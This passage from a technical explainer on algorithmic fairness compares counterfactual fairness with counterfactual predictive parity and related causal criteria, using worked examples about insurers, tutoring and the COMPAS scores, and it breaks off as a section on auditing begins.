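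| Criterion | Facts conditioned on | Routes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | None | All |
| Counterfactual fairness | Attribute and features | All |
| Direct discrimination | None, or the attribute | Direct route only |
| Individual direct discrimination | Attribute and features | Direct route only |
| Indirect discrimination | None, or the attribute | Routes through features that the law doesn't justify using |

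The scheme also includes a combination that Wu and colleagues say nobody had studied, indirect discrimination against a particular individual. They suggest that it is hard to define and calculate. Two causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still imply different effects for the same person, in which case the data only narrow the effect to a range.

Some associations between an attribute and a prediction are not effects of the attribute. In Mitchell and colleagues' hiring example, a long historical process shapes both a person's race and the wealth of the family they are born into, and family wealth then affects who gets hired. This history links race and hiring through what analysts call a back-door path. The causal criteria above permit such paths, but researchers who study health disparities usually include them in the disparity they measure.

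### Predictive parity and business necessity

Plečko and Bareinboim show that predictive parity contains a claim about the effect of the protected attribute, even though it compares only predictions and observed outcomes. They write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with the attribute set to 1, and Y(0) for the outcome with it set to 0. These differ from Y¹ and Y⁰, which are outcomes under different decisions.

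Take the gap in predictive parity among people with the prediction ŷ:

gap = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, ŷ) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, ŷ)

If nothing influences both the attribute and the outcome, the gap is the sum of two terms:

outcome term = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1, ŷ) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1, ŷ)

selection term = P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ(1) = ŷ) − P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ(0) = ŷ)

The outcome term is the average effect of the attribute on the outcome among members of group 1 who have the prediction ŷ. The designer of the predictor cannot control that effect. The selection term compares people who would get ŷ as members of group 1 with people who would get ŷ as members of group 0, using the outcome each person would have in group 0. The designer can change this term because it depends on how the attribute affects the prediction. Predictive parity holds when the two terms cancel.

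The example of the insurer whose customers face dishonest repair shops shows how that happens. The formula works the same way for average costs as for probabilities. Among drivers whose predicted cost is $1,500 under the exact predictor, 10 + 3X − 4A, those in group 1 have an aggressiveness of 1 and would have cost $1,300 in group 0, so the outcome term is +$200. Drivers who would get a $1,500 prediction in group 1 would cost $1,300 in group 0, while drivers who would get that prediction in group 0 would cost $1,500 there, so the selection term is −$200. The terms cancel, and predictive parity holds.

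Suppose the insurer uses the counterfactually fair prediction, 10 + 3U. Race has no effect on it, so the selection term is zero and nothing offsets the outcome term. Among drivers with the same prediction, those in group 1 cost $200 more. Predictive parity requires the predictor to reproduce the effect of race on cost that counterfactual fairness requires it to remove.

Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a criterion called causal predictive parity, which requires the attribute to have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome along a given route. They decide where to apply it using business necessity, the legal idea that an employer or lender may use some features relevant to its business even if groups differ on them. Their procedure divides the association between attribute and prediction into direct, indirect and spurious effects, where the spurious effect is the part due to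 back-door paths. Effects covered by business necessity must be the same size for the prediction as for the outcome, and the others must be zero for the prediction.

Demographic parity and predictive parity are then the two ends of a range. Demographic parity results when business necessity covers nothing, and predictive parity when it covers everything. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the two criteria are complementary and that designers can choose something between them. The well-known conflict between the criteria remains when base rates differ. They give designers a reason for choosing a point in between, but that reason depends entirely on someone deciding which routes are legitimate, a question they leave to law and social consensus.

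They applied the procedure to COMPAS, comparing white defendants in Broward County, Florida, with all other defendants there. They imagined a court that allowed differences due to age and sex but not the direct effect of race or its indirect effect through criminal history and the current charge.

| Size of effect (percentage points) | Reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Plečko and Bareinboim's fair predictor |
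|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Northpointe's predictions fail the first two requirements because the direct and indirect effects should both be zero, and both are clearly larger. The fair predictor's direct and indirect effects were too small to distinguish from zero. But Plečko and Bareinboim say their choice of what the court allowed was arbitrary, and a different ruling would change the target. If the court had allowed the indirect effect, the test would have been whether the 7.7-point effect in Northpointe's predictions matched the 5.1-point effect in actual reoffending. They also built predictors for four possible rulings. The predictor for the strictest ruling came closest to demographic parity and was furthest from predictive parity, while the reverse was true for the most permissive ruling.

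Even if a score meets the criterion, flags based on it may not. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give the example of a company that used to hire 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. An accurate score based on sex alone gives every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. Two points of this 100-point gap were already in the old decisions, and the threshold added the other 98.

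Despite its name, causal predictive parity involves changing the protected attribute rather than a decision. In the classroom where only boys could attend tutoring, the model flagged boys and girls equally often and satisfied counterfactual predictive parity. An analyst who changed the attribute instead would see a 25-point effect of sex on failing. If business necessity covered that effect, the model would satisfy causal predictive parity only if its flags showed the same 25-point gap.

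### The dispute over race and sex as causes

Every calculation above depends on setting A to another value for the same person. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland gave a reason to doubt that this makes sense with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", quoted in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025). An experimenter can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but can't assign someone a race.

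Pearl answers that a cause doesn't have to be something anyone can change in practice. Kusner and colleagues take a similar view, treating a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Marcellesi (2013) argues in *Is race a cause?* that the case against race as a cause rests on two false premises, and that racial discrimination can't be explained unless race is a cause.

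Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a different objection, which would stand even if an experimenter could change anything. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can alter one arrow in the graph and leave the others as they were. An arrow from sex to department therefore presupposes that sex is separate from the pattern of who studies what. They argue that such patterns are part of what sex is as a social status. On this view, if people in a society regard mathematics as a subject for men, that is part of what it means to be a woman there.

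Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the point with religion. A graph could show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. If every Catholic gave up Mass for Saturday services at a temple, modularity would imply that the category "Catholic" was unchanged and kept all its other effects, even though it would have become something else. They accept that individual Catholics may skip Mass or reject infallibility, but argue that comparing such people with other Catholics doesn't isolate an effect of Catholicism without the Mass, because the Mass helps make the category what it is.

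This threatens the first of the three steps, which assumes that each person has background factors that would be the same in any group. The threat is more serious for some features than for others. A taste for red cars is a plausible side effect of group membership, so subtracting it leaves a recognisable driver. It is much less clear what remains of a person's history after subtracting the effects of race on where they lived, how the police treated them and what their teachers expected. The objection also applies to path-specific fairness, because Kusner and colleagues consider the department route a free choice, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider it the pattern that makes sex discrimination a problem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group, as a basis for arguing about which practices are wrong, but these diagrams would not give an auditor a number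 to report.

The most common reply is to study the person making the decision and vary the race that this person perceives, rather than change anyone's race. The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011. An experimenter can do it by sending employers the same résumé under different names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that researchers widely regard such experiments as the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

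This reply leaves out any effect race had before the decision-maker looked at the file. If race affected an applicant's schooling, both versions of the résumé include that effect. As *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out, the résumé experiments are meant to detect what the law calls disparate treatment. For a classifier, the nearest thing to perceived race is the race field in the input, or a stand-in such as a name. The insurer that priced by car colour alone had no such field, so it would pass this test, even though counterfactual fairness was meant to catch that kind of predictor.

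Holding the rest of the file fixed also has a drawback. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejected the idea that discrimination is the effect of changing the race of otherwise identical people. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives the example of a prosecutor who reads arrest files. If the files of a Black and a white suspect both give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white suspect is unusual in a way that the Black suspect is not. A comparison closer to everyday experience might place the white suspect's arrest on the Upper East Side of Manhattan.

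Leavitt argues that both comparisons measure legitimate causal effects. The two files can match on everything except race, or each can have the features typical of its group. A randomised experiment can measure either effect or a mixture of the two, and the choice depends on what the researcher thinks a racial category is. That choice can change the result. In data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but found no preference when those traits were held equal.

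Leavitt's effects compare two different people whom the same prosecutor or voter might encounter, which answers the claim that causal methods can't handle race as a social category. They don't help counterfactual fairness, because it requires the record that one person would have had in another group, and no experiment on decision-makers can produce that record.

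## Why do such similar names denote different notions?

The names are similar because two groups of researchers each put "counterfactual" in front of an existing fairness term. Coston and colleagues started from predictive parity, equalized odds and equality of base rates, and replaced the observed outcome in each with the outcome under a specified decision. Kusner and colleagues started from the general idea of fairness. They found it unclear how criteria such as demographic parity could deal with historical bias, so they used causal models, in which an analyst can change a person's race or sex.

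Coston and colleagues write that in the literature on counterfactual fairness, "the treatment decision is the outcome, and the protected attribute is the 'treatment'". When a school assigns tutors, for example, the student's sex is the treatment and the assignment of a tutor is the outcome. Both terms therefore refer to earlier events than they do in counterfactual predictive parity.

### Names with two meanings

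Coston and colleagues nevertheless use "counterfactual fairness" in both senses, first for the literature on protected attributes and later as the title of the section that defines their own criteria. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, use the phrase only for criteria based on counterfactuals that change the treatment. They warn readers about a "similarly named area of work" whose counterfactuals change the protected characteristic. They don't follow that approach because its causal assumptions are hard to justify for socially constructed characteristics such as race, and because a doctor choosing whom to treat needs to know what would happen without the treatment.

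"Counterfactual parity" also has two meanings. Coston and colleagues use it for all three of their criteria. One of these, counterfactual base rate parity, requires that the same share of each group would have the outcome if nobody got the treatment. Whether this holds depends on the students, so a school can't achieve it by changing its classifier. Mitchell and colleagues use the name for their criterion that compares only average decisions under different values of the attribute. A school could satisfy that criterion by assigning tutors at random, even if far more girls than boys needed one.

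Mitchell and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field, and the symbols do little to distinguish the notions. They write D(a) for the decision a person would get if the attribute were a, while Nilforoshan and colleagues write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have if the decision were 1. X usually stands for a person's features, but in some papers it stands for race.

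The broader term "causal fairness" has also changed in scope. Mitchell and colleagues reserve it for criteria that change the attribute, and treat outcomes under other decisions as part of setting up the prediction problem. Two years later, Nilforoshan and colleagues divided causal fairness into two families, one that changes the attribute and one that changes the decision. Authors still don't always distinguish the two. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which mainly concerns the effect of changing a defendant's race, lists counterfactual predictive parity among the definitions inspired by the "counterfactual notion", so a reader could easily mistake it for another test that changes race.

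### Three ways to make equalized odds counterfactual

The names of error-rate notions are the hardest to tell apart because three groups of researchers each modified equalized odds to fix a different fault.

Mishler and colleagues object that observed outcomes include the effects of past treatment. Their counterfactual false positive rate is the share of people the classifier flags among those who would not have the outcome without treatment:

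P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

This formula uses the prediction the person actually received. The imagined change in the decision only determines which flags count as mistakes.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* that equalized odds can't show how a gap in error rates arose. They imagine a population in which race, prior convictions and another demographic characteristic always coincide. One classifier predicts reoffending from race alone, another from convictions and a third from the other characteristic. All three wrongly flag every black defendant who doesn't reoffend and no white defendants, so their error rates are identical, although only one uses race.

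To separate such cases, Zhang and Bareinboim divide the gap into three counterfactual error rates. Take a white defendant who doesn't reoffend:

- The direct part is the change in the prediction if the defendant were black but had the same convictions and other characteristics.
- The indirect part is the change if the defendant had the convictions that a black defendant who doesn't reoffend would have had, with race and everything else left alone.
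- The spurious part compares black and white defendants who don't reoffend, imagining all of them as white. Any difference that remains comes from characteristics that race doesn't affect.

They prove that the parts combine to give the ordinary gap in error rates:

gap = direct (white to black) − indirect (black to white) − spurious (black to white)

Zhang and Bareinboim therefore use their counterfactual error rates to explain the gap in observed error rates, while Mishler and colleagues use theirs in place of the observed rates. In the classroom where only boys could attend tutoring, for example, the model flagged a third of the boys who passed and none of the girls who passed. It flagged nobody who would have passed without a tutor, so the counterfactual false positive rate that Mishler and colleagues define is zero for both sexes.

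Now suppose the model uses an earlier test score that sex doesn't affect. Changing a student's sex wouldn't change the flag, so the direct and indirect parts are zero and the whole 33-point gap is spurious. The gap arises because the boys who passed include five low scorers who would have failed without the tutor. An auditor using this method would learn that sex doesn't influence the flags, but the method has no variable for tutoring, so it wouldn't identify the cause of the gap.

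Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, raised a third objection, that equalized odds holds only on average and can hide unfair treatment of individual patients. They wanted a test for models that predict deaths in hospital and long stays. Their criterion requires a patient's prediction to stay the same under a change of race or sex, but only if the outcome would also have stayed the same. They named it "individual equalized counterfactual odds", which is easy to confuse with the "counterfactual equalized odds" of Mishler and colleagues.

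The added condition makes the criterion more lenient than counterfactual fairness. The car insurer's exact cost predictor failed counterfactual fairness because it reproduced the dishonest repair shops' overcharge, but it would pass Pfohl and colleagues' test. A perfect predictor changes its prediction only when the outcome changes, and the test excludes those cases.

The table lists the easily confused names. "Reads" refers to the quantity the analyst compares, and "conditions on" refers to the facts that determine which people the comparison covers.

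| Name | Authors | What the analyst changes | What the analyst then reads | What the analyst conditions on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Kusner and colleagues | Attribute | Prediction | Attribute and features |
| Counterfactual fairness (section title); counterfactual parity | Coston and colleagues | Decision | Outcome or prediction, depending on the criterion | Group, alone or with the prediction or Y⁰ |
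| Counterfactual fairness (paper title) | Wastvedt and colleagues | Decision | Prediction | Group and Y⁰ |
| Counterfactual parity | Mitchell and colleagues | Attribute | Decision | Nothing |
| Counterfactual error rates; counterfactual equalized odds | Mishler and colleagues | Decision | Prediction | Group and Y⁰ |
| Counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious error rates | Zhang and Bareinboim | Attribute | Prediction | Attribute and observed outcome |
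| Individual equalized counterfactual odds | Pfohl and colleagues | Attribute | Prediction | Attribute, features and an outcome that the change leaves the same |

### The u-value and its shuffled labels

Wastvedt and colleagues extend the error rates of Mishler and colleagues to groups that combine several characteristics, such as older black patients. Because this creates many pairs of groups to compare, they summarise the gaps between pairs by their average, maximum and variance. They also need a way to judge whether these summaries are large, since small groups will show some gap by chance even if the model is fair.

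Their answer is the "unfairness value", or u-value, which they used in an audit of a COVID-19 risk model. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the patients and leaves everything else in the data alone, including each patient's features, treatment, prediction and outcome. Because the shuffled labels have no connection to the model's errors, any gap between the shuffled groups is due to chance. The analyst repeats this many times and counts how often the real gap exceeds the shuffled gap by more than a chosen tolerance δ:

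u = share of shuffles in which (real gap − shuffled gap) > δ

Suppose the real gap is 0.25, the tolerance δ is 0.1 and the analyst shuffles the labels 200 times. If the shuffled gap is below 0.15 in 190 of the shuffles, the u-value is 0.95, which is strong evidence of unfairness. If the real gap were 0.12, only shuffled gaps below 0.02 would count, and the u-value would probably be close to zero. A low u-value therefore means that the real gap rarely exceeds the shuffled gap by more than δ, though there may still be a gap.

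Wastvedt and colleagues reverse the usual logic of a significance test by assuming that unfairness exceeds the tolerance and rejecting that assumption only if the u-value is low. The usual test assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, so too little data can make an unfair model look acceptable. Small groups can still make the result hard to interpret, because they produce larger shuffled gaps, which lower the u-value for any given real gap.

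A patient who gets a different label in the shuffling keeps the same medical history, whereas counterfactual fairness would require the analyst to work out how that history would have differed. The method's only counterfactual is Y⁰, the outcome without treatment.

### How the confusion reached audit software

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for auditing clinical models across combinations of race and gender. The toolkit's first component calculates ordinary gaps in error rates. The paper describes the second component as a "faithful translation" of Wastvedt and colleagues' method from one programming language to another, and defines its error rates with Y⁰, as the original does.

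However, Souligne and Subbian write that the component evaluates how predictions would differ if people "were randomly assigned different intersectional identities" while their treatment stayed the same. Wastvedt and colleagues instead change the treatment and leave people's identities the same. The two papers also give different formulas for estimating the false positive rate. Wastvedt and colleagues weight untreated patients so that they also represent the treated ones, while the formula in *FairLogue* uses untreated patients without weights.

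The shuffling step may explain the mix-up, though this is an inference from the wording of the two papers. Wastvedt and colleagues write that shuffling simulates a situation in which patients' characteristics are random. A reader who knew "counterfactual fairness" from Kusner and colleagues, and saw the same phrase in the title of the Wastvedt paper, could easily conclude that the random labels were the counterfactual.

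The third component goes further and has no treatment variable. Souligne and Subbian describe group membership itself as the hypothetical intervention. Without a treatment there is no Y⁰, so the component can't correct for past treatment, which was the purpose of the original method. It doesn't test counterfactual fairness either, because it leaves each person's recorded features unchanged. In the car insurer's data, for example, the procedure could change a driver's race label, but her car would still be red.

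Souligne and Subbian tried the toolkit on records from All of Us, a large US health research programme. Their model predicts whether a patient will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. Of the 3,880 patients, 726 had the operation. The first component found large differences between groups in the test data:

| Group | Flagged among patients who had surgery | Flagged among patients who did not |
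|---|---|---|
| Black women | 66% | 39% |
| Black men | 72% | 43% |
| White women | 78% | 28% |
| White men | 45% | 32% |

The largest gap in true positive rates is 0.33, between white women and white men, and the largest gap in false positive rates is 0.15. Looking at race or gender alone would hide much of this disparity, because the gap in true positive rates is only 0.08 by race and 0.17 by gender.

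They then ran the third component with 200 shuffles and a tolerance of 0.1, and the u-values were near zero. They interpret this to mean that, given the patients' other characteristics, the predictions didn't depend systematically on group membership. But they caution that when group and outcome are only weakly related, as they were here, u-values tend towards zero whatever the model does, so low values don't prove fairness. They also describe the u-values as diagnostics of a model rather than causal effects, and advise users to read them alongside the ordinary gaps. Read that way, the low u-values give little reason to dismiss the 33-point difference between white women and white men.

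The choice of outcome is another problem, because Souligne and Subbian describe the model as predicting the need for surgery, but the data show who had surgery, which is itself a treatment. A patient who needed surgery but didn't get it counts as someone the model should not flag. If one group had less access to surgeons, a model could match the records perfectly and still miss many of that group's patients who needed surgery. To apply the original method, an auditor would treat surgery as the decision (D), choose a later outcome such as loss of sight, and estimate how often it would occur without surgery.

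### Three questions that identify a criterion

Since neither the name nor the notation is reliable, a reader can identify a criterion by asking three questions about it.

1. **What does the analyst change?** It may be a decision or a protected attribute, and the new value matters too, as in the two versions of counterfactual predictive parity.
2. **What does the analyst read?** It may be an outcome, a prediction or a decision. In counterfactual equalized odds it is the prediction the person really got, so the imagined change appears only in the answer to the next question.
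3. **What does the analyst hold fixed?** This includes the facts that determine whom to compare, such as having the same prediction, and anything that stays the same when the analyst makes the change. Someone who edits the race field in a driver's file keeps the colour of her car fixed. Kusner and colleagues keep her aggressiveness fixed and let the colour change. Both change race and read the prediction, but they can reach opposite verdicts on the same insurer.

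## Can a classifier satisfy one criterion and fail the other?

A classifier can satisfy either criterion and fail the other. A numerical example about an invented school illustrates both cases and shows why some schools can't satisfy both criteria at once.

### One school and two classifiers

The school has two groups of students, a and b. Each student has a background factor U, a number from 0 to 1 that summarises their circumstances at home (higher is better). Every value of U is equally common in both groups. The local authority has always spent less on group a, so students in that group depend more on their families for a computer and a quiet place to work. Students in group a lack these resources (X = 1) if U is below 0.6, and students in group b lack them only if U is below 0.2. In both groups, 70% of students who lack these resources and 10% of those who have them fail the exam without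 a tutor.

Classifier 1 flags every student who lacks resources. Classifier 2 ignores resources and flags every student whose U is below 0.4.

| | Classifier 1, group a | Classifier 1, group b | Classifier 2, group a | Classifier 2, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Failure without a tutor, flagged | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Failure without a tutor, unflagged | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
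| Students whose flag would differ in the other group | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Classifier 1 satisfies counterfactual predictive parity because, without a tutor, the two groups would have the same failure rate among flagged students and the same failure rate among unflagged students. It fails counterfactual fairness because the flag would change with group membership for everyone whose U lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which is 40% of each group. For example, a student in group a whose U is 0.5 lacks resources and gets a flag, but in group b she would have had the resources and no flag.

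Classifier 2 satisfies counterfactual fairness because a student's U would be the same in either group. However, all the students it flags in group a lack resources, compared with half of those it flags in group b. The failure rate among flagged students in group b is therefore 40%, the average of 70% and 10%. Among unflagged students, a third of those in group a lack resources, and none in group b do. A teacher choosing which of two flagged students, one from each group, should get the only tutor couldn't tell from the flags that the student in group a is much more likely to need help.

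Classifier 2 also requires the school to measure U. Suppose the school knows only each student's group and resources, and estimates U as the average for similar students. The estimates are 0.3 in group a and 0.1 in group b for students who lack resources, and 0.8 and 0.6 for the others. If the school tries to be counterfactually fair by flagging everyone with an estimate below 0.4, it flags exactly the students who lack resources, just as classifier 1 does.

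### How past tutoring changes the picture

Now suppose the exam records come from a year when the school was already tutoring some students, and that the tutoring always works. Among students who lacked resources, the school tutored a random half of those in group a but only a random tenth of those in group b.

| Failure rate among flagged students | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, without tutoring | 70% | 70% |
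| Classifier 1, in the records | 35% | 63% |
| Classifier 2, without tutoring | 70% | 40% |
| Classifier 2, in the records | 35% | 36.5% |

The 28-point gap in the records for classifier 1 comes entirely from tutoring, which lowered the failure rate by 35 points in group a and by 7 points in group b. Theorem 2 of Coston and colleagues addresses this kind of imbalance.

For classifier 2, tutoring hides a gap instead of creating one. An auditor who compared only flagged students would find failure rates of 35% and 36.5% and might well conclude that classifier 2 is the fairer of the two, although its flags, unlike the other classifier's, differ in meaning between the groups. Comparing unflagged students would give some warning, since about 18% of them fail in group a and 10% in group b.

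None of this affects the test for counterfactual fairness, which doesn't use outcomes.

### Why no classifier here can satisfy both

The untreated base rate is 46% in group a (60% × 70% + 40% × 10%) and 22% in group b (20% × 70% + 80% × 10%). Because these rates differ, no classifier at this school can satisfy both criteria. The proof assumes that the protected attribute is independent of the background factors, as it is here.

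1. Counterfactual fairness requires Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(b) to be equally likely to be a flag among members of group a who have the same features. Averaging over all the features in group a gives

   P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | A = a)

2. Once the analyst sets the attribute to b, the prediction depends only on background factors and perhaps on a random draw by the classifier. These have the same distribution in both groups, so

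   P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | A = b)

3. Members of group a actually receive Ŷ(a), and members of group b actually receive Ŷ(b). Combining the two lines gives demographic parity:

   P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

4. In each group, the untreated base rate is an average over flagged and unflagged people:

   P(Y⁰ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A) × P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) + P(Ŷ = 0 | A) × P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A)

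Demographic parity makes the shares of flagged and unflagged people equal across groups. Counterfactual predictive parity makes the failure rate among flagged people, and the failure rate among unflagged people, equal across groups. A classifier can therefore satisfy both only if the groups have equal base rates of failure.

The last step is the familiar conflict between demographic parity and predictive parity. Mishler and colleagues note that this conflict is the same for Y⁰ as for Y.

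A counterfactually fair classifier flags both groups at the same rate, so the 24-point difference in their base rates must appear in the failure rates among flagged students, unflagged students, or both. For classifier 2, the gap between the groups is 30 points among the 40% of students it flags and 20 points among the other 60%, a weighted average of 24 points. A different threshold would change the two gaps but not their weighted average. Even flagging students by lottery would leave a 24-point gap among both flagged and unflagged students.

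A classifier that satisfies counterfactual predictive parity must flag the groups at different rates to account for the difference in their failure rates. Classifier 1's flag rates differ by 40 points between the groups, and failure rates differ by 60 points between flagged and unflagged students, which gives the 24-point gap between the groups' failure rates (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). No rule based on group, resources and U could separate students' failure rates by more than 60 points, so any rule that satisfies the criterion must flag the groups at rates at least 40 points apart. At least 40% of students would then get a different flag if they were in the other group, and classifier 1 achieves this minimum.

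Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both criteria but don't guarantee it. Suppose students lacked resources when U was below 0.4 in group a and above 0.6 in group b. The untreated base rate would be 34% in both groups. Classifier 2 would still be counterfactually fair, but 70% of the students it flagged in group a would fail, compared with 10% in group b.

Kusner and colleagues respond to such conflicts by arguing that a fair predictor should predict only the part of the outcome that the attribute doesn't cause. At this school, that target could be whether a student would fail without a tutor if they belonged to group b. Classifier 2 satisfies parity for this target, since in each group 40% of flagged students and 10% of unflagged students would fail under that condition. But the flagged students in group a don't have group b's resources, and 70% of them will fail without a tutor,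 so the argument is less convincing for a school assigning tutors than for one awarding a prize.

### The dispute over demographic parity

The first three steps of the proof show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the attribute is independent of the background factors. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove this by essentially the same argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They also argue that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair, so the two criteria are basically equivalent.

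The modification treats the prediction itself as the person's background factor. Demographic parity makes this factor independent of the attribute. The new predictor outputs the factor, so changing the attribute can't change the prediction.

Suppose a third classifier at the invented school flags students in group a whose U is below 0.4 and students in group b whose U is above 0.6. It flags 40% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat each student's flag as the same in either group, but 80% of students would have a different flag in the other group.

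In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects the equivalence for this reason. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, calls the mistake reification, which here means treating a mathematical convenience as a real cause. A variable calculated from the predictions need not correspond to anything that would stay the same if the person's group were different.

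Silva's counterexample uses a score with a bell-shaped distribution in each group. The predictor reports how many standard deviations a person's score is above or below their own group's mean. These standardised scores have the same distribution in every group, so demographic parity holds. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the score a person would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. If the correlation is 1, the predictor is counterfactually fair, because someone one standard deviation above the mean in group a would also be one standard deviation above the mean in group b. If it is 0.5, the predictor is not counterfactually fair, because such people would on average be only half a standard deviation above the mean in group b, and many would be well above or below that. Nobody has a score in both groups, so the correlation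 can't be estimated from data.

The two papers disagree partly about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the model. Their theorem covers the case where the analyst starts with only a predictor and can build any model to go with it. The theorem is correct in that case, but a model built so that a predictor will pass provides no evidence about how the predictor treats people. Silva is therefore right to reject the equivalence as a claim about fairness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the equivalence as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness as a definition.

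The incompatibility proof needs only the implication from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity, not the disputed converse. Silva accepts this implication as "clearly correct" when nothing links the attribute to the background factors. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of Berkeley admissions that has no such links. In that model, unequal admission rates for men and women show that admissions weren't counterfactually fair, even if the gap disappears within departments.

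### When the attribute and the background are linked

Rosenblatt and Witter treat independence as part of counterfactual fairness. They reason that background factors represent what a person can control, which shouldn't depend on race or gender. Silva replies that the definition contains no such requirement and even lets a predictor use causes of the attribute. Without independence, step 2 of the proof fails, and a classifier may satisfy both criteria even though the base rates differ.

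Classifier 1, which flags students who lack resources, would satisfy both criteria if the invented school had a different history. Suppose the local authority has spent equally on both groups, so students in either group lack resources if U is below 0.4. But families in group a are poorer because of events before the students were born, so 60% of group a and 20% of group b have a U below 0.4. Changing a student's group wouldn't change her resources or her flag, so the classifier satisfies counterfactual fairness. It also satisfies counterfactual predictive parity, because the failure rates are still 70% for flagged students and 10% for unflagged students in both groups. The base rates are still 46% in group a and 22% in group b.

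The school's records of group, resources and exam results would look the same under either history. An auditor can use the exam results of untutored students to establish that classifier 1 satisfies counterfactual predictive parity. But the auditor needs to know why group a has fewer resources to judge whether the classifier is counterfactually fair. In the second history, the gap in flags comes from a back-door path, and counterfactual fairness permits such a gap.

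In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) identify which group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness under different causal structures. They assume that the attribute doesn't affect the outcome and that effects don't cancel by coincidence. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if the attribute affects whether the records show the outcome correctly, for example because police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution. If people instead enter the data because of their features and their attribute, as when a bank has records only for those who chose to become customers, it is equivalent to calibration, which for yes-or-no predictions is predictive parity.

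They checked this by adding an artificial protected attribute to census data on income and creating a biased dataset for each structure. When the outcome was recorded with errors, their counterfactually fair predictor had a gap in demographic parity of 0.05 percentage points and a gap in calibration of about 82 points. With selection on features, the gap in calibration was only 0.4 points, while the gap in demographic parity was about 14 points. The result for selection doesn't apply to the school example in its original form, where group affects resources and therefore exam failure. It also concerns observed outcomes, so if past decisions changed those outcomes, an analyst would have to redo the reasoning with Y⁰.

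Real datasets often violate independence. The usual way to secure it is to measure every cause of the protected attribute and protect those causes too, which *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes as a very stringent requirement. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) argues that selection can destroy independence even for sex at birth, which is close to random in the whole population. The paper discusses the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. Independence would imply that if the men in the data had been born female, they would as a group have had the same college grades and test scores as the women. That is doubtful if society discourages women from studying law, because some of those men would never have applied if born female.

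They prove that, if independence holds in the whole population, every truly counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity in the selected data if and only if independence survives the selection. They also show that, for some datasets, it can't have survived. In the Adult dataset, a widely used extract from the US census, women are underrepresented. If independence had survived selection, no set of features could give a woman more than about a 48% chance of being in the data. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who meets fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours, so women who meet those rules have a 100% chance, and independence did not survive.

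An analyst who assumes independence anyway will still get demographic parity in the data, because the fitted model guarantees it. But Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic argue that the predictor then has no causal guarantee. At the invented school with the second history, the analyst would wrongly attribute group a's lack of resources to group membership and correct for it. The resulting classifier would flag both groups equally often and fail counterfactual predictive parity, because the base rates still differ.

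*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports that training methods designed to make image classifiers counterfactually fair often failed to reduce gaps in equalized odds, another group criterion, on two collections of face photographs. According to the paper, this may happen because a classifier responds to a trait that is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Changing the attribute does not change such a trait, so the classifier can pass the counterfactual test while its error rates still differ between groups.

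## How is a classifier audited for counterfactual predictive parity?

The records don't contain the untreated outcome (Y⁰) of people who got the treatment, so an auditor testing for counterfactual predictive parity has to estimate it, in five steps:

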